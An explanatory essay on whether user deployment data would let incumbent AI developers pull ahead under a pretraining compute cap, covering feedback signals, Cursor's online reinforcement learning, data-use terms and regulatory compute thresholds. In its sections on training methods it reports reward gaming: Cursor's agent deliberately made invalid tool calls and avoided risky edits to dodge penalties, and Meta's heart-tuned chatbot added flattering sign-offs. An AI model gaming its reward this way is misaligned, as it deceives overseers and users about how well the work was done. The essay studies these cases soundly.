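# Deployment data as an incumbent advantage when pretraining compute is capped

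## What is the claim about deployment data and pretraining caps?

Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing and other data. The resulting base model can continue a passage fluently but hasn't been trained as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers give the model examples of good answers to imitate, and reinforcement learning, in which they let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. Post-training turns the base model into a program that answers questions, or into an agent that completes jobs with many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

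Firms could all pretrain on much the same public internet. Post-training requires tasks, attempts at those tasks and some judgement of which attempts were good, and much of this data does not exist until somebody makes it. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe two ways to get it. People can construct the tasks by hand, or a firm can select the most useful records of what its users do.

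Deployment data consists of the prompts, replies, ratings and edits that a developer stores while people use its model, along with agent trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's work on one task. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a faulty function, rejects the edit it proposes and types a different fix. If the terms of service let the developer keep the record, the developer now has a request, a failed attempt and a version that a competent person preferred, without having paid the programmer to grade anything. In the next round of post-training, the developer can use this record to make the model less likely to produce the rejected edit and more likely to produce the programmer's version.

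A pretraining cap is a legal limit on the computation, or compute, that a developer may use for pretraining, with post-training left free or under a looser limit. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed over the whole of training. People who want to limit training compute mostly give safety as their reason. Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, are concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Limiting compute is attractive because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because auditors can check it and compare it across firms, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining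 compute-based AI policies* points out. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of all training compute, so a limit on training would in effect have limited pretraining. Regulators already use training compute to identify models that may need closer scrutiny, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes, whereas a cap would forbid any pretraining run above the limit. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei, rather than cap compute, would block models that pass set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

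### The argument in five links

The worry about a pretraining cap concerns competition. An incumbent, in what follows, is a firm that already has a strong deployed model and many users when the cap takes effect. An entrant starts to compete afterwards, with few users or none. The claim is that a cap would give incumbents a lead that feeds itself:

1. The cap freezes base models, because no firm may pretrain beyond the limit.
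2. Post-training still improves the models that firms already have.
3. Deployment data is a valuable input to post-training.
4. Only firms with users have deployment data.
5. Better models win more users, who produce more data, so the gap between incumbents and entrants widens.

Business writers call the loop in the last link a data flywheel. The next sections test these links, because the claim depends on some of them more than their brief wording suggests.

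Base models can still improve under a cap on pretraining compute, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same compute, so it is too strong to say that a cap "freezes" them. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, mention the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a model allegedly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 for a tenth of the training cost. The cap also limits only the firms that have reached it. An entrant with enough money can pretrain up to the cap, so the base models of leaders and followers should grow more alike over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reaches a similar result in a theoretical model with a ceiling on performance, where smaller developers gradually catch up with leaders that have already hit the ceiling. For the gap to widen under a cap, incumbents must gain more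 from their users than they lose through this convergence.

There is good evidence that post-training can improve a fixed base model. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Anthropic, xAI and Google gained significantly from pretraining, they add, so a cap would remove a real source of improvement. Epoch AI is less certain that o1 shares GPT-4o's base but treats it as the best guess. On that assumption, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark rose from 50% to 95%. The additional training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining, though part of the improvement came from letting the model reason for longer before it answered. Epoch AI's *Why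 GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives a rough estimate that, with newer methods, $2 million of post-training on top of $20 million of pretraining could match a model that cost about $200 million to pretrain.

The gains in o1 came from reasoning training, a form of post-training that, according to Kourabi and Patel, started with mathematics problems because they are easy to grade. Developers can write or buy such problems, so these gains don't show that users matter. The argument about incumbents depends on whether records of real use add much beyond such problems.

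### An advantage, a lasting advantage and a growing one

Arguments about incumbents and data tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that, at a given time, a firm with deployment data can train a better model than an equally funded firm without it. A stronger claim is that this advantage lasts, because entrants cannot catch up within any period that matters to their investors. The strongest is that the advantage grows, and supporting it requires all five links to be sound.

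Growth in the incumbent's data does not settle which claim is true, because its lead in quality can shrink even as its lead in records grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in a firm's records adds one point to the quality of its model. The incumbent starts with 100 million records and the entrant with 1 million, so the incumbent leads by two points. A year later the incumbent has 1 billion and the entrant 100 million. The incumbent's lead in records has risen from 99 million to 900 million, but its lead in quality has halved to one point. If the entrant's records had also grown only tenfold, the quality lead would have stayed at two points, and the advantage would have lasted without growing. For the quality lead to grow, the incumbent's records would have to multiply faster than the entrant's, which is hard to do from a base of 100 million. These results depend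 on the assumed learning curve, which is the relation between data and quality.

Critics of a slowdown mostly claim that the leading labs would keep their lead. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes several of them. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, puts his institute's model about six months behind the best and expects that after an industry-wide freeze the owner of the strongest model would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, says that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the labs with the most compute, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, warns that rivals shut out of a market can only sell themselves to the incumbent or close. A constant six-month gap would still hurt Bellamy's institute,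 but that is a different claim from the gap widening, and none of the three bases his case on user data.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* acknowledges that leaders may also keep their customers even as their lead in performance shrinks. It gives the example of Google, which had built its chatbot Bard into its search engine and office software. Customers who find switching troublesome may stay even when a rival's model is as good. An incumbent's large market share under a cap would therefore not by itself be evidence that its data had made its model better.

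Whether an incumbent's lead merely lasts or also grows matters to a regulator. If it lasts without growing, a cap harms competition about as much in its fifth year as in its first. If it grows, the harm increases for as long as the cap is in force, and entrants could still be unable to compete after a temporary cap ends.

### Who holds which view

Kartik Hosanagar, of the Wharton business school, makes one of the clearest cases for user data as a durable advantage. In a talk that the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarised (partly with AI, by its own account), he argues that a lasting advantage comes from a product whose users' actions continuously yield signals that improve the model, so that the advantage compounds with scale. He argues that a stock of private data is not enough, and cites BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg trained on its financial data. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on finance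 tasks at its launch, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overtook it within a year. Hosanagar makes this case for a growing advantage without a cap on pretraining compute in mind.

Under a cap, even a static stock of data might keep its value for longer than Hosanagar's argument implies. BloombergGPT lost its lead because general models were improving so fast, and a cap would slow one source of that improvement. But Hosanagar also says that the most powerful flywheel has no human in it. The system writes code, runs the tests and learns from the result. A firm with no users can run that loop if it has the compute and the tasks, so his best example fits poorly with the view that users are the scarce resource.

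Kourabi and Patel give user data a more direct role. They say carefully selected user data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools, to post-train their own competitive models without a large lab's resources. They also think Google is unusually well placed because it can see how hundreds of millions of people work in its products, such as Docs and Sheets, though they expect internal politics to slow its use of that knowledge. Cursor and Windsurf are evidence that user data is valuable, but also that a company can gather it without being a leading model developer, which complicates the argument that it favors incumbents.

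Several policy documents express parts of the same view. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a constant influx of user-generated data that keeps improving models and makes them more valuable. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) says that proprietary datasets help firms create or maintain an advantage, referring to the searches, emails and photos that large technology companies already controlled. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, lists training data, computing infrastructure, models and distribution channels as things that incumbents can use to hold rivals back.

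The International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre sceptical of antitrust action over data, disagrees. Its article *From Data Myths to Data Reality* reports that empirical studies find diminishing returns to data, so that having enough matters far more than having the most. Its main example is ChatGPT, which reportedly drew 206.7 million unique visitors in April 2023, against 19.5 million for Google's Bard, although Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI. Google had earlier overtaken Yahoo despite having less data and fewer users.

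These cases are weaker evidence against the value of deployment data than against the value of data in general. Google and Meta had people's searches and their chats with each other, not records of people correcting an AI model as it worked. Their failure to turn that data into a lead in chatbots doesn't show how much OpenAI has since benefited from data from its own users. The article argues that data specific to a market is more useful to a start-up than a platform's broad data from another market. If so, records from the AI product itself should be the most useful of all, and incumbents would start with most of them under a cap.

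In June 2025, Asoni and colleagues found data feedback loops largely absent from generative AI. A search engine can learn from clicks, but in their view chatbot exchanges are too complex for a self-improving algorithm of the same scale and efficiency. They add that fine-tuning on user data could bring the loops back. According to the paper's disclosures, one of its four authors has since joined an advisory council at Anthropic, and the other three have advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on antitrust matters. The paper's date matters more, because it predates the take-off of AI agents, which Thompson (2026) places in November 2025 in *Frontier Overhangs*. An agent's work on software can produce a much clearer signal than a conversation does, because the tests pass or fail and the programmer keeps or discards the edit.

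Nobody appears to have made the whole argument about caps. Thompson contends that a slowdown would benefit the leading labs commercially, but he reasons from problems that rapid model improvement has created for them. On the data side, Larsen and Dean (2026) come closest in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Their plan to limit the compute used to improve AI puts customer traffic that a firm later trains on in a separate category, as use that feeds back into capabilities. They are concerned with the speed of progress, not which firm gains from it. The five-link argument therefore combines parts that different people developed for other purposes, and nearly all the evidence for those parts comes from years when firms could pretrain as much as they could afford.

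## How does everyday use become training data?

A developer whose model serves many people collects a very large log of requests and replies, but most users never say which replies were good. Developers therefore infer this from the prompts, the few ratings users leave, users' next messages or edits, and the outcomes of tasks that agents carried out.

### What the log contains

Prompts are the most plentiful evidence, since every exchange starts with one. They show what people want from a model, which a developer without users has to guess. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source programmers worked with coding agents such as Claude Code. Of roughly 229,000 prompts, 18.2% asked the agent to explain existing code or behavior, and only 12.1% asked for new code. Most coding benchmarks pose well-specified problems that end in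 a patch, so a developer who modelled its training tasks on them would neglect much of what programmers ask for. A developer can also reuse old prompts as training tasks by having its newest model answer them several times and rewarding the best answers.

Ratings are clearer than prompts but very rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart that people can attach to a reply from its Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Hearts cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one as they say goodbye, so a heart is better evidence of warmth than of accuracy. Hearts also correlate with retention, which Meta cares about. New users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point larger share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the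 chatbot in the second week.

Because so few people rate replies, developers also look at what users do next. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) considered simple signs, such as whether the person answered, how long the next message was and what mood it expressed. Language models can now classify the messages themselves. In *WildReward* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues used one to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. It classified 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The other 82% contained no explicit verdict, and most of those in a sample the researchers checked by hand were new requests.

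Other researchers get much higher counts, largely because they define feedback more broadly. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. They count rephrased requests and questions about something the reply left out as negative feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in 485 of 1,000 multi-turn WildChat conversations. Complaints far outnumber praise however feedback is counted.

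A complaint can teach more than a thumbs-down because it often explains what was wrong with the reply. But users' reactions are not always a good guide. Liu and colleagues found people praising models for going along with improper requests, and Peng and colleagues found people complaining when a model had rightly refused one. Peng's team corrected 572 of these unjustified complaints in a training set of about 186,000 records. Without the correction, the model picked the proper refusal over a harmful answer in 29% of test cases, compared with 90% with it. A firm that trains on raw reactions can therefore seriously damage its model with a tiny fraction of bad records, and having more users does not solve this problem.

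In a coding tool, people also pass judgement without writing anything, when they accept, change or delete a suggestion.

Agent trajectories contain all of these signs plus a record of how the job ended. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Across all the agents, 59.4% of the code they wrote ended up in users' commits (saved versions of a project), and people deleted most of the rest. Users thus judge agents' work far more often than they give hearts in chat. However, these programmers had chosen to publish their sessions, and early adopters working on public code may behave differently from employees working on a company's private code.

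Users sometimes keep bad edits. In sessions where agents wrote nearly everything, users kept more of the code (65%), but their commits introduced 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as commits people wrote alone. Baumann and colleagues warn that users may keep more because they check less. A developer who rewarded every line that users kept would then be training the model to write insecure code.

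### Three ways to train on it

The simplest method is fine-tuning, and the hard part with deployment data is finding good answers for the model to imitate. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent does this for CodeBuddy, its coding assistant. When the assistant offers to complete some code, the system records the text just before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has finished editing there, the system takes whatever is now between those two pieces of text as the correct answer. Another language model trims this to the part that would have been a useful suggestion at the time. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal data.

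Tencent began with a small coding model it had trained on conventional human data. Over five months, the share of the model's suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% at Tencent Cloud and from 25.0% to 37.6% outside the company, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers. Tencent reported these figures from its own product.

Dong and colleagues conclude that the data flywheel gives a widely deployed product a "strategic moat", but their main result only partly supports this. They used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, and acceptance rose from month to month because they got better at selecting and cleaning examples, not because more people used the product. In a separate test on Python code, quality rose, with some outliers, as they increased the number of examples from 30,000 to 200,000. They measured quality in that test by automatically comparing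 outputs with reference answers, not by testing with live users.

Developers can also use users' complaints to fine-tune a model. Liu and colleagues gave a stronger model the original reply and the user's complaint, had it write an improved reply, and trained on the result. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. People can also write the improved replies. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read a subset of chats and suggest better replies, which Google uses to improve its models. An entrant could hire reviewers too, but would have few real chats to show them.

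The second method is to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply and can then score millions of replies that no person has read. The classic approach uses pairs. Let x be a prompt, y₊ the reply that somebody preferred and y₋ the one they rejected, and let r be the score that the reward model gives a reply. For each pair, the developer adjusts the reward model to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss:

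L = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a person prefers y₊. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for the preferred reply gives 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.13 when the preferred reply leads by 2 and 2.13 when the rejected reply leads by 2, so training corrects the model most strongly on pairs it ranks wrongly. Because the loss depends only on the gap, a single score has no meaning on its own.

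Ordinary use seldom produces such pairs, because a person usually sees one reply and either reacts or doesn't. Han and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons. They trained a separate model on a million single replies to estimate the chance that a reply would receive a heart. Peng and colleagues instead sorted users' reactions into four levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained their model to predict the level. It beat all the conventional reward models they tried on a hard test of whether a model can ignore superficial features such as length and style (69.7% against 62.8% for the next best), but did worse than most of them on another widely used test.

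Peng and colleagues also compared training sets of equal size and found that the set with ten times as many users produced a better reward model. This favors incumbents because it suggests that records from a broad user base are more useful than the same number from a few people. But the experiment used only public conversations, which an entrant could download.

A developer can then use the reward model in reinforcement learning. Meta's team combined the heart model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, in a run that took 256 GPUs one to two days, and tested the results on live users with at least a million prompts for each version. Giving hearts a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28% but reduced the helpfulness score further. The most visible change was a bubblier tone. With too much weight on hearts, the model began ending its replies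 with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which were an easy way to earn hearts.

The third method skips the reward model and treats each user's reaction as the reward. Cursor, the coding tool company, has published the most detailed accounts of how this works.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor started with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

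0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%. A model that maximises the reward will therefore make a suggestion when it has a better than one-in-four chance of acceptance and otherwise stay quiet. (The real reward is more complicated and also takes account of the size of the suggestion.)

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. The model varies its behavior, and training makes choices that earned high rewards more likely and choices that earned low rewards less likely. The method estimates how a small change to the current version would change its rewards, so it works only with choices made by that version, which are called on-policy data. After each update, the existing data comes from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new one and record how people respond. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

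The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mostly learned to hold back suggestions that users would have rejected, which makes the product less distracting but is not the same as getting better at writing code.

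Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the following cycle:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users, and its software records how they respond.
2. It collects billions of tokens (fragments of text or code) from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
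3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and updates them.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to make sure that nothing important has got worse.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the new version and starts again with fresh data.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, as are those for Tab, and Jackson and colleagues give no starting values or margins of error. The gains look modest, but a firm that can repeat the cycle every few hours may not need large ones. Cursor still trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments,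 and uses live data to capture how users behave, which it finds hardest to simulate.

The model also found ways to game the reward. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls. The model learned to make an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A subtler problem arose because part of the reward depended on the model's edits. Composer began asking needless questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward, which stabilized the editing rate.

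Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who want to get their work done will object to it. This is plausible for a coding agent that won't edit code, but less convincing when the cheating pleases people, as Meta's affectionate sign-offs did.

The feedback loop will probably change as agents take on longer jobs. Users now react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Cursor expects that users will increasingly leave agents to work in the background and check on them every few hours or less often. Each user would then give feedback less often, but it would be clearer because they would be judging finished work.

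### What the terms allow

Deployment data helps only developers that are allowed to use it. Anthropic used to set itself apart from its competitors by not training on its users' chats, as heise's *Opt-out required* recounts. That changed with Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, which gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to decide whether Anthropic could train on their data. The choice covers Free, Pro and Max accounts, including their use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. According to heise, Anthropic explained the longer period by saying that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago. Anthropic excludes deleted conversations from future training.

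According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations and tasks in its coding agent, Codex, unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. A rating is therefore much more valuable than one bit of information, because it comes with the exchange that the person was judging.

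Google trains its models on chats in the Gemini apps when a setting called Keep Activity is on. The data it collects include both conversations and agent trajectories, which are the steps the system takes to complete a task. If a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes it.

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, announced a similar step in March in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). From April 24 onward, it trains on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of its Copilot assistant unless users opt out. The data can include suggestions that users accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names and ratings. Anthropic and GitHub have both widened their access to user data within about a year, so any estimate of how much data incumbents can use may soon be out of date.

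Business customers get different terms. According to *Data usage*, its guide for Claude Code, Anthropic does not train on code or prompts from Team, Enterprise and API accounts unless the customer chooses to share them. (An API lets other companies build a developer's model into their own products.) OpenAI does not train on data from its business plans or its API by default. GitHub excludes data from Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise, and from any code repository that an enterprise owns. Cursor's Privacy Mode setting prevents training on a customer's code. According to Cursor's *Privacy and data*, it is on by default for everyone in a team. An administrator can stop members from turning it off.

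This probably keeps developers from training on much of the most valuable agent work. In companies, agents work on large private code bases and specialist tasks, and experts check the results. Records of that work would be the hardest for a developer to imitate. But many professionals use individual plans, whose terms do allow training on Claude Code or Codex sessions. Business customers can also agree to share their data, and Anthropic runs a Development Partner Program for those that do. The published terms don't include how much agent work runs under each kind of contract, so nobody outside the developers can say how much of it is excluded from training.

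A cap on pretraining could weaken the barrier. If developers could no longer improve their models by scaling up pretraining, good records of professional work would become more valuable to them, and they would have more reason to offer customers something in return for permission to use them. Large incumbents could probably offer more than entrants.

Companies can also record their own staff. GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft employees led to meaningful improvements, including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, and it plans to add data from its own employees. Tencent's examples also came from programmers at Tencent Cloud. Customer contracts don't restrict this, and the advantage depends on having thousands of engineers rather than millions of users.

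The terms also affect which company gets the data. GitHub may share Copilot data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* describes agreements under which outside providers neither store nor train on a customer's data when Privacy Mode is on. A model developer can therefore collect very little data from its model even when people use it heavily inside other companies' products. The advantage in the five-link argument belongs to firms that own the product people use.

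### How much use there is

In May 2026, Dong and colleagues reported that more than 10,000 people a day used CodeBuddy at Tencent Cloud, each making an average of 273 completion requests, or about 2.7 million requests a day at a single company. Cursor's undated figure for Tab is more than 400 million a day, roughly 150 times as many. By September 2026, the public collection that Baumann and colleagues assembled had reached about 229,000 prompts in total. Prompts to an agent and automatic completion requests are not equivalent, since one prompt can set off many minutes of work, but the public record is still far smaller than the private ones.

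That gap matters more for some training methods than for others. Tencent's 50,000 fine-tuning examples equal less than 2% of one day's requests, so a company with a few thousand active users could gather as many within days, even after discarding most of what it recorded. These examples also remain useful when the model changes, because the training target is the code the programmer finally kept, whichever model made the first suggestion.

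Cursor's method needs much more data. Jackson and colleagues say that even with on-policy data the signal is noisy and that they need large batches to make progress. If collecting the data takes up most of the five-hour cycle, an entrant with one-hundredth of Cursor's traffic would need around 500 hours, or three weeks, to collect an equally large batch for each update. It could update more often with smaller batches, but random variation in users' reactions would then obscure more of the signal. It also couldn't catch up by buying an incumbent's old logs, because those would record how people reacted to a different model.

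## Would a pretraining cap leave this training free?

Cursor's five-hour loop needs compute for every update, so a cap could stop it no matter how much data users supplied. The five-link argument depends on a cap exempting such training, but few serious proposals would cap pretraining alone. The treaty drafts with hard limits do not confine them to pretraining. Laws in the EU and California already count post-training compute toward their thresholds, although these laws impose duties on developers rather than limits. If a cap counted post-training too, a developer could keep updating its model for years only if the regulator treated each update as a separate training run or set the limit very high.

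In 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* made a reasonable case for counting only pretraining. The known scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it, covered only pretraining. Fine-tuning added little to the total and was impractical to measure, because developers fine-tune the same base model many times and often aren't the firm that pretrained it. These reasons suit a threshold that only triggers closer scrutiny, where a small error in the count does little harm. Under a cap, however, firms would have a strong incentive to move their work into whatever the regulator doesn't count, and the gains in o1 suggest that a small uncounted share of compute can account for much of a model's improvement.

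Governments have also left the question open by accident. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations without specifying how to treat fine-tuning.

### Limits in the treaty drafts

The most detailed draft of a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would work as follows:

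- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers may train without oversight.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must report a run in advance, submit their code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement bans the run.
- Post-training has its own, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP per run.

So this is a cap on all training, with a tighter limit on the part that the five-link argument needs to be free.

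The lower limit exists mainly because of models already in use. Scher and colleagues count any training on a model created before the agreement as post-training. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so governments couldn't stop people from using them but could stop large modifications. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that people could keep using these models and could post-train them up to the limit.

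This treatment of older models would give incumbents an advantage unrelated to user data. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a model somewhat behind the frontier, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times what a new firm could legally use. The base models of leaders and followers would then not converge as one would expect if every firm faced the same cap. An entrant could avoid this handicap by starting from an older model with public weights, which the draft also allows.

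The draft would also restrict training methods. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and a separate article would restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose models. An incumbent would keep its records of user behavior but would have less freedom to develop new ways of training on them.

For a firm that updates its model several times a day, the effect of a cap depends heavily on what counts as one run. The draft's articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding up successive runs. They define a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, including iterative self-play, in which a model improves over many rounds of playing against itself. An inspector could reasonably call Cursor's loop a single process of this kind, but Cursor could answer that it finishes, tests and releases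 a new version each time. The draft also restricts training methods designed specifically to evade the thresholds, but Cursor has an innocent reason for its short cycles, since it needs fresh on-policy data.

The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets its upper threshold at 10^24 FLOP, but it prohibits the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above it. It has no exemption for existing models and no separate rule for post-training. Incumbents would have to withdraw any model above the threshold and would lose the service that brings in their data. They could still use their old logs to train a smaller model. Miotti expects countries to lower the threshold over time as algorithms improve, so a model that was legal at first could become illegal without any further training.

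A regulator could count still more broadly by including every computation that contributed to a model. The total would then include post-training, the compute behind the base model, and the compute behind any other model that generated some of the training data, traced back through earlier models in the same way. A firm could not avoid this count by training on another model's output.

### Thresholds in current law

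The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count this compute. A developer whose model will pass the threshold may keep training it, but must notify the Commission within two weeks and assess and reduce the risks.

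The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pretraining run starts, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects the developer to track the total compute. A firm that updated its model every five hours would therefore have to add up the compute used in each update. This is open to some dispute, because the recital that explains the threshold refers to activities before deployment, and Cursor's updates happen after deployment.

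The European Commission is more lenient with a firm that modifies somebody else's model. Such a firm normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which the Commission's *General FAQ* describes as exceptional. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An entrant building on an open model could therefore do a lot of post-training before it had those duties, while an incumbent's updates to its own model would count from the beginning.

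California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Crossing the threshold is legal here too, but large developers must write, publish, follow and annually review a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks (Mayer Brown, 2025).

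Legislators who wanted a cap would probably borrow existing definitions. If they borrowed from either of these laws, the cap would include post-training.

### How long a limit would last

For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the Commission gives a standard approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, P is the number of active parameters.

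Take an illustrative model with 32 billion active parameters that trains on 5 billion tokens in each cycle. The token count is an assumption, since Cursor says only that it collects billions. One cycle then costs

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^9) = 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

At one cycle every five hours, a year has 1,752 cycles and costs about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. How soon the developer would hit a limit depends heavily on how the regulator counts, even if nothing except the loop uses up the allowance:

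| What the regulator counts | Limit | Time until the loop reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Each cycle as a separate run | 10^23 FLOP | Never (a cycle uses about 1%) |
| The whole loop as one run | 10^23 FLOP | About 3 weeks |
| All cycles added together | 10^24 FLOP | About 7 months |
| All cycles added together | 10^25 FLOP | About 6 years |
| All cycles added together | 10^26 FLOP | About 60 years |

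MIRI's draft sets the 10^23 limit for post-training. If each cycle counts as a separate run, the developer stays below even the reporting threshold, so it could run the loop indefinitely without reporting it. If the whole loop counts as one run, the developer has to seek approval after about two days and stop after three weeks. The last two rows show what would happen if legislators turned the EU and Californian thresholds into caps. At those levels, a model of this size could keep learning from its users for years.

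A larger model would reach the limits sooner. With ten times as many active parameters and the same number of tokens, the developer would use up 10^24 FLOP in three weeks instead of seven months. A cumulative limit would normally include pretraining. A developer that used 90% of a 10^24 FLOP allowance on pretraining would have 10^23 left, enough for three weeks of updates to the illustrative model. It would have to decide how much base model quality to give up for more time to learn from users.

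### The attempts that users pay for

The arithmetic so far covers only the training itself. Reinforcement learning also needs attempts at tasks, and producing them requires running the model. When a customer pays for a coding agent to fix a bug, the developer runs the model and logs the attempt as ordinary service. An entrant without customers has to find or invent a bug and run its own model on it purely for practice. A regulator may count only the entrant's run toward the cap, even when the computation is identical.

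Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token. The illustrative entrant would use another 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP to produce the 5 billion tokens for one cycle, a third of the compute needed to train on them. If the regulator counted this compute too, the entrant would reach a cumulative limit of 10^24 FLOP in a little over five months, compared with seven for the incumbent.

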